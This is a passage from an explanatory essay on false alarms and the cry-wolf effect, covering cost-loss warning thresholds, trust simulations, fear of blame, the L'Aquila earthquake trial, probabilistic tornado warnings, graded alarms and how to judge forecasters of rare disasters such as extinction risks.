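The 1/2 is the average loss without any warnings. Inside the brackets, the first term is what people spend on protection and the second is the loss they avoid. If compliance is fixed, the best threshold is the cost-loss ratio, as in the basic model. Roulston and Smith then assumed that compliance rises with the threshold, so that q = w. The best threshold becomes

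w* = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] ÷ 3,

which is about 58% when protection costs very little. The UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high under the basic model. Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify it.

But q = w is a very strong cry-wolf effect. The false alarm ratio in this model is (1 − w)/2, so each ten-point rise in the ratio cuts compliance by 20 percentage points, whereas the telephone survey implied a fall of about four points. The table compares these two effects for a cost-loss ratio of 10% and a loss of 100, assuming that everyone would comply if there were no false alarms. Without warnings, the average cost would be 50 a day.

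| Fall in compliance per ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio | Best threshold | Daily cost at a 10% threshold | Daily cost at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 points | 20% | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| 20 points | 59% | 46.0 | 33.2 |

If the cry-wolf effect is as large as in the survey, the best threshold doubles, but moving to it saves only about 2%. With the much stronger effect, the move saves 28%. Even then, the service recovers less than half of what it lost through poor compliance, so it would gain far more by persuading people to comply in some other way.

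Raising the threshold also helps less when the danger is rare. In a second version of the model, high probabilities are less common than low ones, and people's tolerance of false alarms can vary. The savings from a higher threshold can exceed 50% if high-probability forecasts are fairly common and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. The savings fall below 5% if such forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, because people then respond only to near-certain warnings, which the service can hardly ever give.

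### Trust that changes with each warning

In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance depends on the threshold and never changes while the threshold stays the same. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, instead simulated a community whose trust changes after each flood warning. Its preparedness is

preparedness = ½ × memory of past floods + ½ × trust in warnings,

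where everything is measured from 0 to 1. Memory fades by half about every 25 years and recovers after a damaging flood. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. If a flood comes with a warning, then

damage = damage without a warning × 0.2^preparedness,

so a fully prepared community suffers a fifth of the damage that an unprepared one does. Three false alarms in a row lower trust by 0.3 and preparedness by 0.15. The next correctly forecast flood then does about 27% more damage, even before any fading of memory.

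In simulations covering 1,000 years, the flood-warning service did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, even when protection cost nothing. When the researchers left trust out of the model, the service did best by warning at the slightest sign of a flood. The best threshold was higher still if each false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a missed flood. Trust mattered most to communities behind high levees, because they flood so rarely that memories fade and the service gets few chances to win back trust with a correct warning.

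That last result depends partly on the assumption that a quiet year without a warning does not increase trust in the service. If people noticed how often the service was correctly silent, they would have reason to trust it more, and the best threshold would presumably be lower. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their trust equation. They also point out that high thresholds in real services show that forecasters believe in the cry-wolf effect but do not show that it exists.

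The simulations may partly explain why field studies disagree. Total losses change little when the threshold is near its best value, because the harm from a few more missed floods roughly cancels out the benefit of greater trust. If national services already use sensible thresholds, comparing damage between regions would reveal little. This would explain conflicting casualty studies better than conflicting compliance surveys, since a loss of trust should still affect how many people act on a warning.

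### Why people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters

Experts may keep quiet about a risk to avoid looking foolish, even if they aren't considering which warning threshold is best for the country. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman, Winter and Lewis, 2024) reports ten studies of this, with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that a new virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged.

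The researchers told half the participants that the public would know who had issued the warning, and the other half that they would remain anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 among named participants and 5.25 among anonymous ones, while concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively. Named participants still leaned slightly towards warning, so fear of blame weakened their willingness but did not eliminate it.

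To test whether people fear blame more when a risk is unlikely, Caviola and colleagues compared risks with about the same expected harm. Some of the 539 Americans in another study imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million. They rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. The team gave similar choices to 498 elected local officials, who imagined writing a newspaper article about a possible loss of revenue. They also asked 500 AI researchers about warning of harms from advanced AI.

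| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely but severe risk | Likely but smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| US adults | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Local officials | Preference for signing the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The differences are all in the expected direction, but they are modest and based on what people said about imagined situations. In a version of the storm study done in China, the 381 participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined. The best evidence from practice is the 2012 change in American tornado warnings, which followed public criticism of false alarms, but that change involved a whole service and a common danger.

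People who issue warnings are right to expect more blame after a false alarm. Caviola and colleagues found that observers, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justified if the danger never came. Psychologists call this tendency to judge a decision by its result outcome bias, and the students and NASA staff who rated a project manager after a near miss showed it too. Caviola's finding does not establish whether people who warn expect the right amount of blame, which would require comparing their predictions with observers' ratings of the same warning.

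People were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anybody could see in the sky, or when somebody else had already warned, since they would then share any blame. After a false alarm, observers trusted a warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing.

Caviola and colleagues used a simulation to show how one expert's warning can lead others to speak up. The experts most convinced of the danger, or least worried about their reputations, speak first and make it safer for others to follow. This helps when many experts have kept a justified concern to themselves. But the first to speak will often be those with the highest estimates of the risk, so the public may hear an exaggerated view before a typical one.

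Anonymous warnings are another possible remedy, although the experiment probably made them look more useful than they are. Real decision-makers would want to know who was warning them, and they could not easily question an anonymous expert or check that person's record. Anonymous experts would also have one less reason to be careful. An institution could instead regularly ask its experts to list the risks they see, including speculative ones. This could reduce the fear of blame without hiding anyone's identity, because the experts would be answering a question rather than raising an alarm.

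### How much blame would be right

An expert deciding whether to warn faces the same personal calculation as an intelligence official deciding whether to act. If a false alarm costs the expert a and silence before a real disaster costs b, warning is the better choice for the expert when p > a ÷ (a + b). For this personal threshold to match the public's cost-loss ratio, C/L, the penalties must satisfy

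b ÷ a = L/C − 1.

With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the penalty for a missed event would have to be 99 times the penalty for a false alarm for an expert to warn whenever precautions are worthwhile. If it is only five times as large, the expert will keep quiet about any danger less than about 17% likely. Penalties this unequal are hard to arrange, because a disaster can be a thousand times worse than the precautions against it, but the penalty of losing a job doesn't grow with the size of the disaster. But an expert who could go to prison for a missed event and suffers almost nothing for a false alarm has a reason to warn too often.

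### The L'Aquila trial

Seven Italians went on trial and faced possible prison sentences after an earthquake struck L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009. The events behind the trial began with an attempt to prevent a false alarm. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and on 29 March a laboratory technician named Giuliani, who measured radon gas as a hobby, told the authorities to expect a strong earthquake within a week. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024) explain in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* that radon levels do change with seismic activity but produce too many false alarms to predict earthquakes reliably. Giuliani had also named the wrong town, Sulmona, about 40 kilometres from L'Aquila.

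Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, announced that Giuliani would face prosecution for alarming the public. He then called the Major Risks Commission, a group of experts who advise the government, to a meeting in L'Aquila. According to Eos, he described the meeting in a wiretapped conversation as a "media move" to calm people down. The experts met on 31 March and concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out.

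The public heard a more comforting message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, in a television interview that he recorded a few hours before the meeting and that aired after it. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes him as saying that scientists had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Most experts reject the idea that the small tremors were making a larger earthquake less likely.

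In the hours before the earthquake, two noticeable tremors led some residents to spend the night in their cars, while others stayed indoors. The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and killed 308 people. In the criminal case, prosecutors argued that 29 of the dead would normally have gone outside after such tremors but had stayed at home because of the reassurance.

The seven defendants in the L'Aquila earthquake trial were charged with negligent cooperation in manslaughter and injury (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk inadequately and given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Many foreign reports wrongly said that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake.

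| Decision | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, October 2012 | Guilty, six years in prison each | Guilty, six years in prison |
| Appeal, November 2014 | Acquitted | Guilty over 13 of the 29 deaths, two years, suspended |
| Court of Cassation, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

The original prison sentences were two years longer than prosecutors had requested, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. On appeal, the judges found that only De Bernardinis's words had a proven link to the actions of some victims, The Scientist reported. The final ruling completely cleared the other six defendants, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by Italy's geophysics institute, INGV. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported that Bertolaso was acquitted in a separate trial that year.

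The only conviction that survived was therefore for false reassurance, not for silence or a missed event. The difference matters because residents already had an easy precaution of their own, which was to spend the night in their cars. According to research cited by Demichelis and Ongaro, a run of tremors can make a large earthquake up to a thousand times more likely and still leave the probability very low. Evacuating the whole city for weeks would have been hard to justify on such a probability, but a night in the car might have been reasonable. An official with nothing useful to add could have left people to follow their usual habit.

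Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the appeal's outcome was appropriate because the experts' analysis was technically correct. But she did not think this excused them from considering how others would use their analysis, and said scientists need to take responsibility for how they communicate such information.

### Warning too much

Italian officials soon complained that the convictions had made scientists too cautious. On 31 January 2013, three months after the first verdict and before the acquittals, tremors in the Garfagnana valley in Tuscany led local councils to advise thousands of people to sleep in their cars or in emergency shelters. No major earthquake followed. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes the new head of Civil Protection, Franco Gabrielli, who called such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila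 sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who thought a risk was between zero and 40% would now report 40% to protect themselves, even if they believed it was closer to zero.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Gabrielli's department had an interest in criticising a verdict against its own former deputy head, and the president of the geophysics institute thought poor communication between the scientists and local officials was also to blame. The evacuation also had a precedent in January 1985, when people in the same valley left their homes after an earthquake alert on television, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano (2013). No earthquake followed then either, and critics accused Civil Protection of causing a false alarm.

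If Maffini was right that the scientists inflated their figures, even a council with a sensible threshold would have more false alarms. A council that had decided to evacuate at a risk of 30% would do so when scientists reported 40% but privately thought the risk was 2%. Raising the threshold would not properly fix this, because the council could not tell the inflated estimates from the honest ones.

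## Probabilities and graded alert levels

The Tuscan councils could judge the scientists' estimate by only one night, but a long series of estimates is easier to check. If scientists repeatedly give a 40% chance of an earthquake and one follows only one time in fifty, they are overstating the risk.

Stating a probability may also protect an honest forecaster, as the road-salting game suggested. A dry day contradicts "there will be a flood" but not "there is a 20% chance of a flood". People can also compare the probability with their own cost-loss ratio. At 20%, one resident might move the car while a neighbour with a frail parent leaves.

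### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Suppose that two services each make 200 flood forecasts:

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Floods expected | Floods after the first service's forecasts | Floods after the second service's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 29 | 16 |

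The first service is well calibrated. The second exaggerates the chance of rain, since it rained on only 16 of the 40 days (40%) for which it forecast a 70% chance, but no single day could have revealed this. A dry day is 80% likely if a 20% forecast of rain is right and 90% likely if the true chance is 10%, so seeing one barely helps to tell which figure is correct.

Even a long record can leave it unclear whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If a service forecasts a 20% chance of flooding 100 times and that figure is right, there will usually be between 12 and 28 floods. If the true chance is 10%, there will usually be between 4 and 16, so 14 floods would fit either figure. A service that makes five such forecasts a year needs 20 years to make 100. Until then, it is hard to tell from the record whether a forecaster who gives probabilities is careless or honest.

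A forecast can also be calibrated without being skillful. In the town with 10 dangerous days in 1,000, a service that forecast a 1% chance every day would be perfectly calibrated but would not tell anyone when to take shelter.

### Advice, probabilities or both

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared telling people what to do with giving them probabilities in a cost-loss game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for half of them and 25 for the others. Everyone knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%. Some students learned nothing more, some saw the exact probability for each round, some received only the advice "take the risk" or "take the cost", and some saw both. The advice was based on the same probabilities and always favored the choice that would cost less on average.

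When paying costs 75, a student with no forecast should always take the risk, because the average loss is only 50. A forecast is useful mainly when the probability rises above 75% and the student should switch to paying. Ordinary life is similar, in that people carry on as usual until a warning gives them a reason to act. When paying costs 25, students should usually pay and use the forecast to tell when they can safely stop. The table gives the share of rounds in which students made the better choice.

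| Cost | Better choice | No forecast | Advice | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Keep taking the risk | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| 75 | Switch to paying | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| 25 | Keep paying | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| 25 | Switch to taking the risk | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |

Advice worked better when students only had to stick to their habit, and probabilities worked much better when they had to change it. Giving students both kept most of each gain. The second row matters most for a warning service. Students given only advice ignored 38% of the recommendations to protect themselves, while those who also saw the probability ignored 18%.

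Bolton and Katok attribute much of this difference to a cry-wolf effect. They counted as an error every earlier forecast that had pointed to the wrong choice in hindsight. By their estimates, each error cut the odds that a student would follow the next forecast to switch by about 9% with advice alone, and by about 5% if the student could see the probability. Practice raised those odds. On balance, students who saw probabilities became slightly more likely to switch when they should, while students with advice alone became slightly less likely to. Errors did not make students less likely to follow forecasts that agreed with their habit, presumably because people fall back on habit when they stop trusting a forecast.

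Many of these errors, however, were missed events rather than false alarms. If all probabilities were equally common, which fits the averages in the paper, about 31 forecasts in 100 pointed the wrong way. When protection cost 75, only about three of these were false alarms. The other 28 were losses in rounds where the forecast had favoured taking the risk. When protection cost 25, the proportions were reversed, but there the errors made students less willing to stop protecting themselves. The game is therefore good evidence that errors make people return to their habits, but weaker evidence that false alarms make people take fewer precautions. In the British game of ten seasons, missed events made people pay more for protection.

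The game also shows that giving a probability does not fully protect a forecaster from blame. Students relied less on the stated probabilities after a run of errors, even though those probabilities were exactly right. They may have rounded an 80% chance up to "yes" and then counted the other 20% of cases as mistakes.

In a second study, with 118 students and a cost of 75, Bolton and Katok told some of the students how the advice weighed the cost against the expected loss. The explanation slightly reduced the effect of past errors but did not significantly improve the students' choices. Explaining the rule had also failed to help in the road-salting game.

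### Tornado warnings with a percentage

Everyone inside the area of an American tornado warning gets the same message, although some places are much more likely to be hit than others. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that compared this kind of warning with five versions that included probabilities. People who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more.

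People who saw probabilities made better decisions overall about sheltering when the edge of the warned area marked about a 30% chance of a tornado, but not when it marked 10%. With the edge at 10%, they made more correct decisions where the chance was high but fewer where it was low. In interviews, people who had experience of tornadoes said they would not take shelter at 10%, though they would look for more information and pass it on, which may explain why the lower figure worked less well.

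Forecasters also update their forecasts as a real storm approaches. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students seven successive forecasts for each of 40 imaginary storms. After each forecast, students could take shelter, decide not to, or wait. Shelter cost 303 points at first and 447 by the end, and being hit without shelter cost 1,500, so the cost-loss ratio rose from about 20% to about 30%. One group saw the watches and warnings now used in the United States, where a watch means that tornadoes are possible and a warning means that one is imminent or under way. The other groups saw a percentage, a range such as 25–40%, a colour, or a colour with a range.

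The researchers set the categories so that a warning, or the colour orange, appeared exactly when sheltering was the better choice. Students could therefore have made the best possible decisions just by obeying the label. But students who saw percentages made better decisions than those who saw watches and warnings, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Percentage ranges worked about as well as single percentages, which is useful to forecasters who are unsure of the exact probability.

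The labels led students to think a tornado was much more likely than it was. When the true chance was between 25% and 40%, students overestimated it by 34 percentage points with a warning, 42 with a colour and 18 with a percentage. As a result, students with watches and warnings sheltered from 37% of storms, compared with 26% for those with percentages. Sheltering less often was sensible at the game's prices. It might not be for someone who can reach a basement in two minutes, because their cost-loss ratio is far below 20%. A plain warning could then save lives by making a tornado seem more likely than it is, at least until people noticed how seldom one came.

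Percentages raised trust less in this experiment than in the one by Qin and colleagues. After learning what each storm had done, students rated their trust at 50 out of 100 with percentages and 43 with colours alone. Neither figure differed significantly from the rating for watches and warnings.

For a master's thesis, *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) randomly assigned 347 people to see either traditional or probabilistic warnings three times. On average, those who saw traditional warnings thought a tornado was more likely and more severe, and had stronger intentions to protect themselves. The probabilistic warnings did not take significantly more mental effort to read, so confusion probably doesn't explain the difference. Fields concludes that the probabilistic warnings raised the perceived threat in the most dangerous places and lowered it farther away. Such warnings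 are meant to do this, but a service that switched to them should expect fewer people to take shelter at the edges of the warned area, where a tornado will occasionally strike.

### Alarms with several levels

A service that does not want to publish percentages can use a few alert levels instead. The levels may stand for how likely an event is, how severe it would be, or some mixture, and people easily confuse these. Gulacsik and colleagues told their students that every storm would have equally strong winds, but those who saw colours tended to expect more damage when the colour was warmer. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues reported the same confusion among people recruited online (*The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, 2020). This confusion could be dangerous when a violent storm is unlikely to hit, because residents may take the colour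 for a low probability to mean a mild storm. People may also disagree about the order of the colours. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study in which 58% of participants ranked the colours of the old US terrorism alerts in a different order from the one the government intended.

Engineers have studied levels of likelihood more closely. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students the simulated chemical plant described earlier, with no way to check the alarms. Each of three alarm systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 43% of those were faulty. One system showed a red light for all 68. The others divided them into two or three levels, with messages from "potentially too high" to "too high".

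| System | Level | Alerts | Share true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students answered every red alert in the graded systems, but almost none of the yellow ones in the system with three levels. The cry-wolf effect was now concentrated in the alerts least likely to be true. Graded levels led to fewer wrong decisions, mainly because students repaired fewer good containers. The number of faulty containers they let through did not fall significantly.

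In the system with three levels, about six of the 34 yellow alerts concerned a faulty container, and students ignored nearly all of them. As in the earlier plant experiments, ignoring them was sensible under the rules but would be dangerous in a real plant, where calling an 18% chance of a fault "yellow" might lead people to treat it as no alarm.

If people act only on the upper levels, a single alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. *Do we really need more stages?* tested this in the same simulated plant by adding such a system, in which 69% of alarms were true. By design, it missed more faults than the other systems. But students responded to nearly all of its alarms, so together they and the system missed fewer faults than with any of the alternatives. This is rare experimental support for raising a threshold to protect compliance. The result depends on a strong cry-wolf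 effect at the lower threshold, and the students again could not check whether an alarm was true.

People pay more attention to lower-level alerts when they can check them. In an earlier experiment at the same plant, students who could not check responded to 99% of the upper-level alerts and 31% of the lower-level ones, compared with 70% of alarms in a system with one level. Other students, who could look at the underlying data before responding, checked 92% of the lower-level alerts. Similarly, the people Qin and colleagues interviewed planned to look for more information before deciding whether to shelter if the chance of a tornado was 10%. A low-level warning may therefore do more good if it comes with advice to take an easy step, such as turning on the radio, than if it comes with the same advice as a high-level one.

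## Warnings about rare, averted or unobservable events

A service that forecasts floods several times a year can build a useful track record in a couple of decades. Someone who warns of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, or of a collision with a large asteroid, may go a whole career without seeing one. The public must then judge that person mostly by years in which nothing happened.

### Learning from quiet years

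Suppose that one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, and that you consider them equally likely to be right. A quiet year is 95% likely if the first expert is right and 99.9% likely if the second is. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others, Bayes's rule gives the chance that the first expert is right after n quiet years:

0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.95ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ).

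After three years this is 0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.997), or about 46%. The table gives the same calculation for three claims, each starting at 50% against a rival risk estimate of 0.1%.

| Claimed yearly risk | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 | After 30 | Quiet years until the rival is 20 times as likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 49% | 48% | 43% | About 330 |
| 5% | 49% | 46% | 38% | 18% | About 60 |
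| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 5 |

Quiet years therefore count heavily against someone who is confident that disaster is near, and very little against someone who thinks it unlikely in any given year. A disaster is much stronger evidence, because it is 50 times as likely under a yearly risk of 5% as under one of 0.1%. If it came after ten quiet years, the chance that the expert who estimated 5% was right would rise from 38% to 97%.

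Precautions can also remain worthwhile after the warner has lost some credibility. The average of the two experts' figures, weighted by how likely each is to be right, is a yearly risk of about 2.6% at the start and 1.9% after ten quiet years. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, precautions remain worthwhile for almost 30 quiet years. If the first expert had claimed a yearly risk of 50%, the average would be down to 0.15% after ten quiet years, and precautions would no longer be worthwhile.

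### The boy who cried "5%"

In a modern retelling of Aesop's fable, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. Only some of them come the second time, and nobody comes the third time, when a wolf appears and eats everyone.

If the boy is right that each alarm has a 5% chance of being a wolf, two alarms in a row will both be false 90% of the time, so two false alarms gave the villagers almost no reason to think he was wrong. They should have expected about 19 false alarms for every wolf. Whether they should respond to a 5% chance depends on their cost-loss ratio, which is presumably well below 5% when the wolf might kill them.

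But the retelling assumes that the boy is honest and that 5% is the right figure, and real villagers would know neither. Aesop's original liar could also have shouted "5%", and he would have been much harder to catch, because even if there were no wolves, it would take 59 false alarms before the record was 20 times as likely with no wolves as with a true 5% chance each time.

### Dangers that grow

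Scott Alexander's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* extends the point to dangers that increase over time. In its example, a doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg, so the patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous, so the patient was wrong to count the warnings as three failed predictions.

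In cases like this, trust in the warner can reasonably fall while the danger rises. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg. If it is not, the smallest fatal dose is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 mg up to 1,000 mg. The patient tries each of these doses in turn, starting with 100 mg.

| Steps survived | Chance the drug is harmless | Chance the next step is fatal |
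|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 91% | 9.1% |

By the last step, the patient has good reason to think the drug is harmless, but the risk of taking the next dose is almost twice what it was at the start.

Alexander makes the same argument about increasingly powerful AI systems and about the fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the West sent Ukraine new kinds of arms. If two theories seem equally likely at first, the chance of a nuclear attack after each new kind of weapon might be 2% under one and 0% under the other. Three deliveries without an attack should then lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

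The argument does not excuse every failed warning. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. There is no reason to think this becomes more likely with each election, so her failures should count against her in the usual way. If you gave equal weight to her estimate of 90% and your own of almost zero, your combined estimate would start at 45% and fall to 0.09% after democracy survived three terms.

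People agree that a large enough dose of any drug is dangerous, but they often disagree about whether the danger from a new technology or a hostile government is growing. For someone who is unsure, a long quiet period should count as some evidence that it is not growing.

### Warners whom no outcome could embarrass

A warner who always gives a low probability, or always says that the next step might be the dangerous one, can explain away any quiet period. The explanation may be correct, but someone who knows nothing about the danger could give it too. If no outcome could count against the warner, the public cannot tell skill from alarmism. This is the best reply to both the retold fable and Alexander.

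In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, yet the two would have nearly identical logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

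That figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, which makes the small difference between them hard to distinguish from luck. If they answered the same questions and the other assumptions held, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern risks below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the figures were probably too high, because that result would be only about 5% likely if the figures were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

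However, nobody can collect 300 outcomes for a forecast that humanity will die out, and skill at forecasting other things may not carry over to this one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that you would not believe a good election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, and anybody with the same records could check his calculation.

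Even a long and accurate record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes earlier proofs that an ignorant forecaster can pass a test of calibration whatever happens. Roughly, the forecaster keeps track of which stated probabilities have been too high or too low, and chooses the next forecasts partly at random so that the errors even out. Other tests have the same weakness if they use only the forecasts and outcomes and are unlikely to fail someone who knows the true probabilities.

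Olszewski and Sandroni's test avoids this by requiring a complete theory in advance, including the probability the forecaster would give after every possible sequence of events. A government could not easily use this mathematical construction, but it suggests asking warners what they would expect in situations that have not yet come up. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that forecasts and outcomes alone can be enough to test a forecaster when the order of events carries no information, as with repeated tosses of the same coin.

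Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, disagrees, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also objected that people who cannot estimate a risk cannot be confident that precautions against it are unnecessary. When a warner has no track record, there is less reason to trust their estimate, but the danger is no smaller, and they may have other evidence for it.

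### Why a correct warner may never see the event

Some events are too rare to test one expert's warnings. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an expert who gives exactly that warning has a 61% chance of seeing none in a 50-year career (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Pooling warnings about many different rare events helps, because 100 unrelated dangers of this kind would produce about one disaster a year. The pooled record would show whether the warners were right on average, but not which of them to believe.

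People avert some other disasters, and quiet years are then even weaker evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk without precautions at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and precautions prevent nine disasters in ten. With precautions in place, the yearly risk is 0.5% if the first expert is right and 0.01% if the second is. Ten quiet years would then lower the first expert's chance of being right from 50% to 49%, compared with 38% if no one had taken precautions. As with the year 2000 bug, people can learn more from places that did little to protect themselves.

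Finally, a disaster may leave nobody to record it. Anyone alive to count past warnings of human extinction will count every one as a false alarm, however skilled the forecasters were. The false alarm ratio for these warnings is therefore always 100%, so it can't measure the forecasters' skill. It is less obvious whether humanity's survival so far is evidence that the risk is low.

### Survivors and clean records

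This question came up when people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. According to an official report, natural collisions in space would be far more likely to trigger such a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival of those collisions for billions of years gives a false sense of security. Even if such disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the risk would be on a planet that had escaped by chance.

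Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put numbers on the effect, developing a simple model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the probability of a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, in some past period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. Among histories that still contain human observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

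P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q).

Suppose each of 1,000 planets had a 50% chance of a past eruption, and observers had a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets would escape an eruption, and observers would survive one on another 50. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, would therefore have an eruption in their past, although the true probability was 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no observer would ever find a trace of one on their own planet, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues call these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. They expect it to distort risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars when the estimates rely on traces left on Earth. Counting asteroids through a telescope avoids the problem.

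Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our survival does not distort estimates of the eruption rate. Survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose you know that the Earth has had three eruptions, each with a 0.1 chance of survival. The chance of surviving all three was 0.001, whether eruptions are common or rare. Once you know about the three eruptions, your survival is therefore no further evidence about the rate, and you can estimate it from the geological record in the ordinary way.

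Thomas addresses the worry that nobody could have observed their own extinction by imagining Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. Jill could have seen a fatal eruption but did not, which is clearly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts. He differs from Jill only in who he is, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should draw the same conclusion.

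*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to reach a similar conclusion. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and you do not know which you have. If you pull the trigger and survive, you should be almost certain that you picked the safer gun. Someone who thought survival was no evidence would have no preference between keeping the same gun and switching for the second round. A player who always switched would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for a player who kept the same gun.

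The post accepts that the anthropic shadow could exist under two special assumptions: that there are a great many inhabited planets, and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Somebody would then find a clean record no matter how dangerous planets were. But it is hard to say what "the same point" means for aliens, or why only those observers should count.

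The objections seem stronger than the original argument, and they matter most for natural hazards. Thomas cites a calculation that humans would be about a million times more likely to survive for 200,000 years if the annual risk of natural extinction were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000. If survival were no evidence about the risk, this calculation would give no reason to favour the lower figure.

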